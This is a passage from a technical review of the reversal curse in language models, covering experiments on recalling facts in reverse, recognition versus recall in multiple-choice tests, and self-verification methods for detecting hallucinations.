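Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. The title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored the food and water there. When the rats were hungry later, they ran straight to the food, so they had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. The researchers argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to do this. They illustrate the argument with four cases:

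| Text in the prompt | Question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Plato taught Aristotle | Who taught Aristotle? | Correct |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Wrong |

In one experiment, transformers were trained from scratch on 20,000 invented facts about 1,000 entities, along with the reverse of 19,800 of those facts. They still scored close to zero on the other 200 reversals. Wang and Sun's transformers did learn to reverse facts from this kind of mixture, but only after very long training.

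The researchers then added retrieval. During both training and testing, a program put the original training sentence for each question in the prompt, along with a few unrelated ones. The models could now reverse the held-out facts very well. Unrelated sentences alone barely helped, so the improvement came from the fact itself, not the longer prompt.

The models also had to learn to use information in the prompt. In the main experiment, one in eight training sequences gave a fact in both orders. Without those sequences, accuracy on the held-out reversals was about 12%, even with the right sentence in the prompt.

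The experiment doesn't show how well a real search would work, because the program was set up to fetch the right sentence every time. Word order should matter less for a search than for recall, since a search for the title of Daphne Barrington's film can match a sentence wherever the title appears in it. But a search can miss a rare document or return one that is wrong.

In another experiment in the paper, the models learned codebooks that each paired 40 symbols with codes, and practised encoding messages with them. Some pairs appeared in a codebook but never in a practice message. The models could recite these pairs, and could encode with them when the codebook was in the prompt, but almost always failed to encode with them when it wasn't. Reciting and encoding both go from symbol to code, so reversal did not cause the failure.

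### A fact that answers one form of question but not another

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this kind of failure with invented countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions, dialogues and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, they trained both copies on identical text, in which 1,000 new facts appeared only as statements. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the new facts.

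| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The first row shows that both copies had learned the new facts. The large differences in the rows below must come from the first stage, before either copy was trained on anything about these countries. The statement-only copy still scored zero on "- Capital of X:" after training four times as long on the new facts.

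The earlier practice helped even when it covered something other than capitals or used false answers. Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" was 90.0% after practice with currencies and 63.9% after practice that paired each country with another country's capital. Changing the end of the prompt from a colon to "is", as in "- Capital of X is", raised the statement-only copy's score from zero to 94.8%.

Jang and colleagues also copied the network's internal activity, just before the answer, from a prompt that worked into one that failed. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Copying activity from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%. The model had therefore already stored the capital, and the activity it was missing was mostly not specific to that country.

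All of these prompts give the country and ask for the capital, so they are forward questions. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the model has not learned to answer questions worded that way. It doesn't show that the model failed to learn the fact or, on a reverse question, that direction caused the failure. To rule out a problem with the wording, an experimenter can use the same wording to ask for other facts that the model learned in the order of the question.

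However, the form of the question can't explain the whole reversal curse. Practice with a question form carries over to new facts, but practice with reversal often does not. It helped neither Allen-Zhu and Li's models nor those in *Latent learning*. GPT-3 could also answer forward questions in new wordings but couldn't answer reverse questions.

The effect of form may be smaller in larger models with broader pretraining. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the statement-only version already scored 60.3% on "- Capital of X:".

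### Reverse questions in 2025 and 2026

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* has the best recent test of reverse questions. It covers thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A question counts as reverse if its answer comes before the clue in the article. The researchers asked each question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without, and the models could not use search.

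The comparison between the two directions included only facts that a model could complete when given the article up to that point. This favours forward questions, because completing the article, like answering a forward question, requires producing the second entity. The bias must be small for GPT-5, which could complete at least 95% of the facts.

Each question came in two wordings, one close to the article and one more natural. This moderate change of wording made no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. Direction still matters for these models, but the effect is much smaller than the fall to zero on invented facts. GPT-5's gap was 9 percentage points, and written reasoning cut it to 2.

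*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still illustrates the reversal curse with a result from 2023, GPT-4's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. No one seems to have published a similar test on the models released later in 2026, or on any model that can search the web, so it is unknown how well the best current models answer reverse questions.

### Three ways round the reversal curse

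A model can answer a reverse question correctly without reversing the fact itself. For example, its training text may also have stated the fact in the other order, though this is less likely for facts that few texts mention.

Rare facts are harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in the test, and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Among the facts it could complete, it answered questions about 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning. Rare facts may be more likely to appear in only one order, but they also appear less often overall, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of direction.

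A model can also list candidates and test each one, as Chaudhry and colleagues' model did. This can work for Tom Cruise, who would be on most lists of famous actors, but is much less likely to work for someone as obscure as Daphne Barrington.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined what models write before they answer simple factual questions. The text tended to list possible answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for a search, and rarely contained logical steps. The researchers extracted the recalled facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The model kept most of the benefit of reasoning, measured over repeated attempts at each question.

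Some of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model seems to use the extra computation. The study did not separate forward from reverse questions, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-5's improvement on reverse questions comes from testing candidate answers.

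When a model's written reasoning contained an invented fact, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. A model that tests candidates could therefore misremember an actor's mother and accept the wrong person.

A model may also answer a reversed question by looking the answer up. The search puts the fact in the prompt, and models since GPT-3 have been able to reverse facts given there. If the search finds the right document, the direction of the original training should hardly matter. The answer then comes from the document, so it is not evidence that the model has the reverse fact in its weights.

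An experimenter can rule out all three by using invented facts stated in only one order and turning off search and written reasoning. With real people, it also helps to choose parents and children with different surnames, so that the name in the question gives no clue to the answer.

Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment comes closest to such a test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still had difficulty with pure reversals, even with written reasoning. This suggests that the small gap on Wikipedia facts is largely due to training text that gives the facts in both orders and to candidate answers that are easy to generate. But the two tests used different models and different kinds of facts. A direct comparison would test one current model on both well-known facts and new facts stated in a single order, with reasoning and search turned on and off.

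## Picking the right name from four options

A search puts the whole fact in the prompt, but a multiple-choice question gives only the correct name among wrong ones, so the model still has to recall from its weights which name fits. Lin and colleagues gave such questions to models that had failed ordinary reverse questions. The models usually picked the right name if their training had put the name before the description. Models trained with the description first could not pick the right name from four options, even when they could write it unaided.

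### The same facts, written and chosen

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on sixty invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. In the training text, the name came before the description for thirty of them and after it for the other thirty. They trained each model for three passes through the text and repeated everything with three random seeds.

They then asked about every celebrity in both directions, using open questions and four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. The wrong options came from the same group of thirty as the right one, so a model could not succeed just by picking a name that had followed a description in training. The table covers questions that give the description and ask for the name. The "writes" columns show ROUGE-1 recall, which for names should be close to the share of answers the model got right.

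| Model | Name first: writes it | Name first: picks it | Description first: writes it | Description first: picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.3% | 64.8% | 93.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.2% | 70.3% | 91.0% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.7% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.3% | 71.2% | 84.6% | 28.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.9% | 72.3% | 93.6% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |

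After name-first training, Llama-3 8B almost never wrote the right name but picked it from four options 78.3% of the time. A model would get that score if it recognised 71% of the names and guessed the rest. After description-first training, Mistral 7B wrote the right name 94.2% of the time but picked it only 22.3% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Reversing the question made little difference to multiple-choice scores, and the order of the training text still predicted them. When the question gave the name and offered four descriptions, the models scored 65% to 75% on name-first facts and 24% to 28% on description-first facts.

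Factors other than direction can also leave a model able to recognise a fact but unable to produce it. Davidson and colleagues found that after further training on unrelated facts, models' ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. Llama-3 8B had no such trouble producing the facts here. It scored 94.4% at writing the description from the name, so it had learned the facts well in the forward direction.

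The Mistral result is stranger, because the question follows the order of the training text and the answer appears in the prompt. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, since it answered the same kind of question about the other thirty celebrities. Lin and colleagues also gave five of the six models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fine-tuning changed their scores by less than two points.

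### Starting from the name

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a "thinking bias". They propose that when a question is about a person, the model starts its recall from the names in the prompt, even if starting from the description would work better.

In one multiple-choice question, the model must pick the director of *A Journey Through Time* from Owen Larkspur, Daphne Barrington, Keith Silverton and Mallory Blackwood. Barrington's name came before her film's title in the training text, so a model that starts from her name can recall the film and match it to the question. Lin and colleagues told the fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to write down the most relevant fact before answering. It wrote that Daphne Barrington was the film's director, and chose her.

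In another question, the model had to pick the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* from Uriah Hawthorne, Xavier Pendleton, Aurora Chamberlain and Katrina Shelton. The training text had put the description before the name, so the model had not learned to recall the symphony from Hawthorne's name. It wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose him. Yet the same model gave the correct answer, Hawthorne, when the question had no options. When asked about Hawthorne, it described him as a meteorologist who had predicted a great storm.

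On this account, a model picks Daphne without reversing anything, because the options give it a short list of candidates and it can recall forwards from each name, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule and four people.

Without options, a model has to supply the candidates itself. Chaudhry and colleagues show one successful attempt, where the question described a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model went through 22 other people before it reached Dominic Mullins. It also credited two of them with the same mystery series, although each description belonged to only one person. The researchers had also trained it to write random names from the dataset so that the right name could come up. A list of options removes the need to search, but the model can still recall the wrong description for a name.

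### What the models wrote before choosing

To test their explanation, Lin and colleagues counted how many of the facts the models wrote down had a name as the grammatical subject. For questions that gave a name and offered descriptions, at least 90% did. This is weak evidence, because each of these questions contains only one name and asks about it. The questions that give a description are more informative. The table shows the results for these, along with the accuracy of the same four models with and without the written fact.

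| Training order | Model | Written fact has a name as subject | Correct, answering at once | Correct, writing a fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Llama-2 7B | 82.1% | 64.8% | 56.5% |
| Name first | Llama-2 13B | 94.6% | 70.3% | 48.9% |
| Name first | Vicuna 7B | 93.5% | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| Name first | Vicuna 13B | 97.4% | 72.3% | 33.0% |
| Description first | Llama-2 7B | 70.5% | 26.8% | 42.2% |
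| Description first | Llama-2 13B | 89.0% | 27.8% | 44.0% |
| Description first | Vicuna 7B | 80.6% | 28.8% | 47.8% |
| Description first | Vicuna 13B | 78.6% | 24.8% | 27.7% |

The models mostly wrote names first, as the explanation predicts. The original chat models did the same with questions about 149 real celebrities, making the name the subject 91% to 98% of the time.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation less well. Writing a fact down lowered every score on name-first facts and raised every score on description-first facts. If recall from names fully explained the results, writing a fact down should have helped with name-first facts and made no difference to the others. Lin and colleagues note only that name-first facts still did better overall.

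The instruction to write a single fact may explain the drop. A model that begins its sentence with a name has to choose one of the four before writing anything about any of them. When the question gave one name and four descriptions, the model did not have to choose a name. Writing a fact first then raised accuracy from about 65–68% to at least 96% in three of the four models, and from 67.6% to 78.8% in Vicuna 13B. A model that answers immediately may be able to recall something about all four people in parallel, much as Wang and colleagues' small transformers retrieved two facts in parallel to compare them.

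The rise on description-first facts also shows that the subject of a sentence doesn't always indicate where recall began. Llama-2 13B began 11% of its answers with something other than a name. If all of those answers were right and the rest were guesses among the four options, it would score 33%, but it scored 44%. It probably sometimes recalled the name from the description but wrote the name first, as English speakers usually would.

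### Which words influence the answer

Lin and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the two Llama-2 models. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with a table $A_h$ of weights that set how much each position in the text draws on every earlier one. The researchers multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to it, and combined the heads:

$$I = \left|\,\sum_h A_h \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

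The symbol $\odot$ means that matching entries are multiplied. An entry of $I$ is large when the model uses a connection heavily and a small change to that connection would alter the loss. At the position where the model gives its answer, the researchers compared the connections coming from names with those coming from descriptions. The connections from names were stronger in the middle and later layers, both for real celebrities and for the invented ones.

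When a prompt had four names or four descriptions, they used the strongest of the four, which favours whichever kind of text is in the options. That can't explain the result, because names also came out ahead when the prompt had one name and four descriptions. A more serious concern is that they averaged over all the words in a name or description, because a long description with two or three important words gets a low average, while a two-word name does not.

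### Larger models, novels and very long names

The pattern held in models with 70 billion parameters. After name-first training, Llama-2 70B wrote none of the names correctly but picked the right one 66.1% of the time, while Llama-3 70B wrote 3.3% correctly and picked the right one 65.7% of the time. After description-first training, the two models wrote 97.5% and 95.8% of the names correctly but picked the right one only 27.0% and 26.7% of the time.

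The same pattern held for novels. Lin and colleagues invented sixty, such as *Nebular Deceit*, about the inauguration of the first president of a Mars colony. Half of the training facts put the title first and half put the plot first. The models could use only the title-first facts to answer multiple-choice questions, and they scored slightly lower than they had with the celebrities. The bias therefore seems to favour names in general, including titles.

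Names are usually shorter than descriptions, and it might be easier to recall information from a short phrase. To test this, the researchers gave the celebrities names about as long as the descriptions, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". After name-first training, the two Llama-2 models picked the right name 51.7% and 57.2% of the time, about 13 points less than with shorter names. After description-first training, they stayed near chance. Length therefore has some effect, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two training orders.

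Lin and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining text. They took about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences containing people's names and had Llama-3 70B judge whether the name was the subject. The name was the subject in 76.9% of the usable sentences. They see a strong causal link, but a count of sentences can't establish one. Someone could test this by pretraining two small models, one on text that mostly puts names first and one on text that mostly puts descriptions first, and comparing their answers to the same four-option questions.

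### Attempts to train the bias away

None of the remedies that Lin and colleagues tried got the models to choose correctly on description-first facts. Scores stayed near 25% even when they extended the training from three passes to twenty.

They also added a second group of invented celebrities, again with the description first, and trained the models on multiple-choice questions about this group with the correct answers. They mixed the questions with the facts in some versions and put them afterwards in others, and some of the answers included a written recall step. The models learned to answer new questions about the second group but still scored close to chance on the original group, so they had not learned a method they could apply to other people.

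The last attempt used BICO, Lv and colleagues' method of training Llama to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. With name-first training, it raised Llama-2 7B's score for writing the right name on the open reverse question from 0.3% to 92.1%, but lowered its score for picking that name from 64.8% to 55.2%. With description-first training, the model still picked the right name only 24.5% of the time. A method that fixes the reversal curse on open questions can therefore leave multiple-choice answers no better, or make them worse.

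### Whether the models just match words that occurred together

Lin and colleagues argue that the models don't simply pick whichever name appeared near the description in training. Names and descriptions occurred together equally often in both groups, but the models did worse on description-first facts. If they had relied only on which names and descriptions appeared together, without learning how the two are related, they should have done equally well on both groups.

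The reply counters any explanation that ignores order. It does not establish Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the models understand that Daphne Barrington and the director are the same person, because a model that has learned only that the film tends to follow her name could pass the test. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that even models trained to answer in both directions store the two directions separately, so picking the right name is poor evidence that a model has stored a single fact it can use both ways.

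Another experiment suggests that co-occurrence is more useful for writing answers than for choosing them. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on text about invented countries, their capitals, and the animals those cities were famous for. One version of the text stated the facts directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". Another assigned colours to several cities and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital. The right city appeared with Andoria no more often than the wrong ones, so the model had to use the colour to connect Andoria to its capital.

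| Model | Direct statements: open question | Direct statements: four options | Facts linked by colour: open question | Facts linked by colour: four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 53.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |

After training on direct statements, the models also gave the right city almost the same probability whether or not "not" was added to the end of "The capital city of Andoria is". Zhang and colleagues conclude that direct statements mostly teach a model which words appear together. That was enough for a perfect score on open questions but not for doing well on multiple-choice ones. If they are right, co-occurrence probably doesn't explain the high multiple-choice scores on name-first facts.

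Their result also complicates the name-first account. These models were much better at writing answers than at choosing them, even though the sample sentence puts the country's name before its capital's. Lin and colleagues don't explain where recall starts when both halves of a fact are names. So the order of names and descriptions can't be the only reason a model fails to pick an answer it can write.

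Zhang and colleagues found another cause in the network itself. They undid the fine-tuning in one group of layers at a time and tested the model. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, while open answers learned from direct statements depended mainly on the middle layers. When they reset the upper two thirds and trained the model again on the same text, Llama-3 8B's multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and the 70B model's from 42.5% to 67.3%. Nobody seems to have tried this on description-first facts about people, where Lin and colleagues' remedies failed.

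### Why the right name can be easy to pick but no more probable

Berglund and colleagues found that, after the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. This is compatible with a model picking the correct name from four options 78.3% of the time, because the two tests measure different probabilities. In the log-probability test, the prompt contains only the description, and name-first training did not teach the model to produce the name from it. A four-option question also contains the names, and the model can produce a description from each name.

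The near-zero score that Lampinen and colleagues got from their fine-tuned model fits this explanation. They compared the probabilities of four names but did not include the names in the prompt. A shortlist used only for scoring doesn't help the model, because the model never reads the names and can't start its recall from them.

The comparison with Lin and colleagues is inexact because Lampinen and colleagues used a different model, which was also biased toward names that had followed descriptions in training. A cleaner test would use one model and four names from the name-first group, and score the names with and without the list in the prompt.

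### Later tests with real facts

The closest follow-up is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which has a four-option version of each of its open questions about Wikipedia facts. One reverse question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The wrong options match the type and theme of the right one, though the wording of this question rules out Friends Again.

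When the models chose from four options, the disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' results on name-first facts, and extends them to much stronger models and to facts learned in pretraining. The study interprets the reversal curse as a failure of recall, and argues that the models have the association in both directions. But a model doesn't need both directions to answer a four-option question, because it can recall facts about each band in the forward direction and look for Bobby Paterson among them.

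Davidson and colleagues tested recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on past stock index levels, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For some periods, these models too could judge a proposed answer well above chance but rarely produce the right one. These tests did not vary the order of training, so they can't show whether the name-first bias persists.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the description-first half of Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which models wrote the right name but then failed to pick it from the four options. The Wikipedia questions are a poor substitute because encyclopedia articles usually name their subject before describing it.

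## Checking a model's claims by asking from the other end

A person who doubts a model's answer can ask the same model a follow-up question and check whether the two answers are consistent. Several methods do this automatically, without a search engine or other outside source. Some of the follow-ups are forward questions, and others are reverse questions, which a model may fail even though its claim is true.

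The people who designed these methods mostly used real facts and did not record the order in which the training text stated each one. We therefore infer the direction of each check from how people usually write.

### From the person to the place

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston.

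The researchers measured this by putting 56 questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", to Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct. When they asked about each listed person separately, about 70% of the answers were correct.

Direction could explain the difference. Biographies usually name the person before the birthplace, so "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" follows the usual order, while "Name politicians born in New York" reverses it. This is an interpretation that Dhuliawala and colleagues don't offer. They credit the improvement to breaking the task into simpler questions and to leaving the draft out of the context when the model answers them, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when they are in its context.

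The length of the list may matter too, because a model that has started a list tends to keep adding names even if it can't recall any more that fit. The two percentages also measure different things. A person has only one birthplace, but each list question typically had about 600 correct answers. The model didn't have to recall any particular person, so in that respect the list question is easier than an ordinary reverse question.

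Chain-of-Verification also helps when the direction doesn't change. In another test, the model wrote biographies of named people, so both the draft and the follow-up questions went from the person to the facts. The score for factual accuracy rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That means supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, and unsupported ones from about 7.3 to 3.5. Direction therefore can't be the only reason the method works. To measure how much direction matters in the list test, an experimenter could ask for a single politician born in New York, in a fresh prompt each time. If accuracy stayed near 17%, the length of the list would not be the cause of the low accuracy.

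Even in the easier direction, the check makes many mistakes. Llama's lists averaged 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones before the check, and 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong after the most accurate version of it. Nearly two thirds of the names on the final lists were still wrong. If the revision added no new names, it kept 64% of the correct names and 23% of the wrong ones.

Open follow-up questions also worked better than yes/no questions. On a harder set of lists, which included the endemic orchids of Vietnam, 22% of the final names were correct when the model asked itself open questions and 19% when it asked yes/no questions. ChatGPT gave the right birth date for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, July 29, 1957, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. Both questions put his name first, so the mistake came from ChatGPT's tendency to agree and not from the direction of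 the question.

A follow-up question can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tried Chain-of-Verification with four models on facts about chemical compounds. For formation energies, the error rate was 29.5% with the method and 31.3% without it, which the paper counts as no improvement. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers because it relies on what the model already knows.

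### From the description to the name

Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, built a check that works in the opposite direction. They had ChatGPT write short encyclopedia articles about 300 subjects, 100 from each of three groups defined by the number of Google search results. Human annotators found false or unverifiable claims in 78 of the articles.

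In the more accurate version of the check, ChatGPT lists the claims in an article without naming its subject. In a new prompt, it must then name the subject that fits the list and give the percentage of the claims that subject meets. The article passes if ChatGPT gives exactly the right name and reports a match above 90%. The reasoning is that a false description should lead to the wrong subject, or to none.

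Yang and colleagues report the share of faulty articles that failed the check, and the share of articles that failed the check that were faulty. Readers can use these two figures to work out how many true articles failed.

| Search results for the subject | Faulty articles that failed | True articles that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 34 of 40 (85%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 17 of 24 (71%) | 12 of 76 (16%) |
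| Over 1 million | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 86 (23%) |
| All | 60 of 78 (77%) | 65 of 222 (29%) |

The reverse check caught most of the faulty articles, but more than half of the articles that failed the check were true. When Yang and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether each article was factual, it answered yes for all 300, so the reverse check was still a large improvement.

The failures on 65 true articles look like the reversal curse. ChatGPT had written each article correctly when given the subject's name, but couldn't name the subject when given the description. Failures were most common for the least-documented subjects, whose few mentions probably give the name before the description. But rare names are hard to recall whatever the order, and the study didn't vary the order of the training text, so rarity alone could explain the failures.

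Yang and colleagues mainly blame how names were matched. For an article about Maximilian II Emanuel, ChatGPT answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", the same person, and for "History of Jordan" it answered "Jordan". Both counted as failures. When the researchers let a model decide whether two names referred to the same thing, a larger share of the articles that failed were actually faulty, but the check missed many more faulty ones. Mismatched names don't obviously explain why obscure subjects failed so much more often than well-known ones, so they are probably not the only cause.

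A weaker model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, rejected more true articles. The same arithmetic gives it a failure rate of 57% to 59% on these articles, depending on the version of the method. ChatGPT had written the articles, so part of this increase may come from gaps in Llama-2's knowledge.

Some errors pass this check because the model makes the same mistake in both directions. One article said that the National Hockey League had 31 teams, although a 32nd had joined in 2021. ChatGPT's information was also out of date, so it identified the league from the description.

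### From the answer to the question

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) asks a model to reconstruct a question from its own answer. The first prompt shows several questions with their answers, then a new question, which the model answers in the same style. A second prompt shows the same examples with each answer before its question, then the model's new answer, and the model writes a question to follow it. The model repeats this second step five times, with more randomness each time.

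Another model converts the original question $Q$ and each reconstruction $Q^*_k$ into vectors, $v(Q)$ and $v(Q^*_k)$. The score is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{v(Q)\cdot v(Q^*_k)}{\lVert v(Q)\rVert\,\lVert v(Q^*_k)\rVert}$$

An answer that scores below 0.91 counts as a likely invention.

The questions were about the cast of a film, the author and year of a book, or the capital of a country. Yehuda and colleagues compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the original question several times, without reversing it, and checks whether the new answers support the first one. The table gives balanced accuracy when the same model answers and reconstructs the question.

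| Model | Films: reconstructed | Films: asked again | Books: reconstructed | Books: asked again | Capitals: reconstructed | Capitals: asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 73.9% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 62.9% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 75.0% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 95.8% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2 13B | 74.6% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 69.3% | 99.1% | 89.1% |

Reconstructing the question did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The researchers noticed that when a model had invented an answer, it often invented the same one when asked again, so the repetition seemed to confirm it. A question from the other end is less likely to trigger the same mistake. This advantage has to be weighed against the true claims that reverse checks reject.

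The result for capitals shows that a reverse check can work almost perfectly. GPT-3 named every capital correctly, so its 99.4% means that only one of 181 true answers failed the check. The model had probably learned these facts in both directions, since many texts mention the country first and many others the capital. For films and books, balanced accuracy combines the errors on true and false answers, so it doesn't show how many true answers failed.

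Yehuda and colleagues describe three ways this check can fail. Some answers fit many questions, so even a correct answer may lead back to a different question. A model can also "hallucinate back and forth", inventing an answer and then recovering the original question from it. Using several models to reconstruct the question made this less common. Finally, the check can miss an error in a mostly correct answer. If a model adds one wrong actor to a film's cast, the other names still identify the film.

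Researchers still use the method for comparison. *CHORD* (2026) includes it in tests that also cover programming and tasks for AI agents. In the programming tests, the model has to recover only the user's general goal, because nobody could reconstruct the exact request from the code.

### When any valid question will do

Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, gave 16 models an answer and asked for any question with that answer. Given "triangle", for example, a model could ask what shape people use to rack the balls in eight-ball pool. The researchers compared this with ordinary question answering on 3,443 question-answer pairs.

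In 31 of 32 comparisons where the answer was a name or other text, writing a valid question was slightly easier for models than answering one. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because a model writing a question about Vincent van Gogh can start from his name and use any fact it recalls about him, which is usually the forward direction. In a true reverse check, it would have to recover one particular subject.

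Numbers were much harder. For Llama-3 and Command-R, accuracy on whole numbers was more than 80 percentage points lower when they wrote a question for a given answer than when they answered a question. Many of the errors came from questions that required complicated arithmetic. Told to write a question with the answer 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. Order in the training text probably doesn't explain mistakes like this.

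The models could often catch these errors by answering their own questions. GPT-4 answered 77, which exposed the mistake, and Claude Opus answered its own invalid question correctly in 33% of cases. This checks a backward step, from answer to question, by going forward from question to answer. A mismatch reveals an error but not whether it is in the question or the answer.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

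The value of a reverse check depends on how often true claims pass it and how often false ones do. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true, and the check passes 33% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. The 33% is GPT-4's success rate in Berglund and colleagues' test on celebrities' parents. The 80% and 1% are assumptions.

Out of 1,000 claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. The check passes 264 true claims and 2 false ones, and it fails 536 true claims and 198 false ones. By Bayes' rule,

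$$p(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{264}{264 + 2} \approx 0.99 \qquad\qquad p(\text{true} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{536}{536 + 198} \approx 0.73$$

A pass therefore raises confidence in a claim from 80% to about 99%, while a failure lowers it only to about 73%. Rejecting every claim that failed would discard 536 true claims along with 198 false ones.

The next table varies the share of true claims that pass and keeps the other assumptions fixed. The 74% is GPT-5's score on reverse questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, and the 93% adds the 19 points it gained from written reasoning. The model in the first row has a complete reversal curse, so it recovers the subject of a true claim no more often than that of a false one.

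| True claims that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 80% |
| 33% | 99.2% | 73% |
| 74% | 99.7% | 51% |
| 93% | 99.7% | 22% |

The check provides no information in the first row of the table, but a failure in the last row is strong evidence against a claim. However, GPT-5's scores come from Wikipedia facts that the model could already complete in their original order. A claim about an obscure person, or something that appears in only a few texts, could be much closer to the first row.

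The value of a pass depends on how many false claims also pass. If 10% of them did, instead of the assumed 1%, then in the case where 33% of true claims pass, a pass would raise confidence to 93% and a failure would lower it to 75%. Written reasoning could increase false passes as well as true ones, since Gekhman and colleagues found that invented facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely. They also found that accuracy improves when a system favours lines of reasoning whose factual statements are all correct.

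Yang and colleagues' results allow the same calculation without assumed figures. Of their 300 articles, 74% were true. Among those that passed the check, 90% were true, compared with 52% of those that failed, so here too a failed check did not settle whether an article was true.

Repeating a failed reverse check adds little. If the model has never learned to get from the film to Daphne Barrington, it will fail on the tenth attempt for the same reason as on the first. GPT-4's 33% already counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts succeeded. It is more useful to run the check on similar claims known to be true. If most of those fail, a failure on a doubtful claim is only weak evidence against it.

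### Restating the claim in its trained order

A checker can avoid the reversal by putting the claim back into the order of the training text. Suppose a model has named Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The checker writes "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and measures the log-probability of everything after the name. It then replaces the name with a rival's and measures the same words again. If A is the name in the claim, A′ a rival and B the description, the evidence for the claim is

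$$\log p(B \mid A) - \log p(B \mid A')$$

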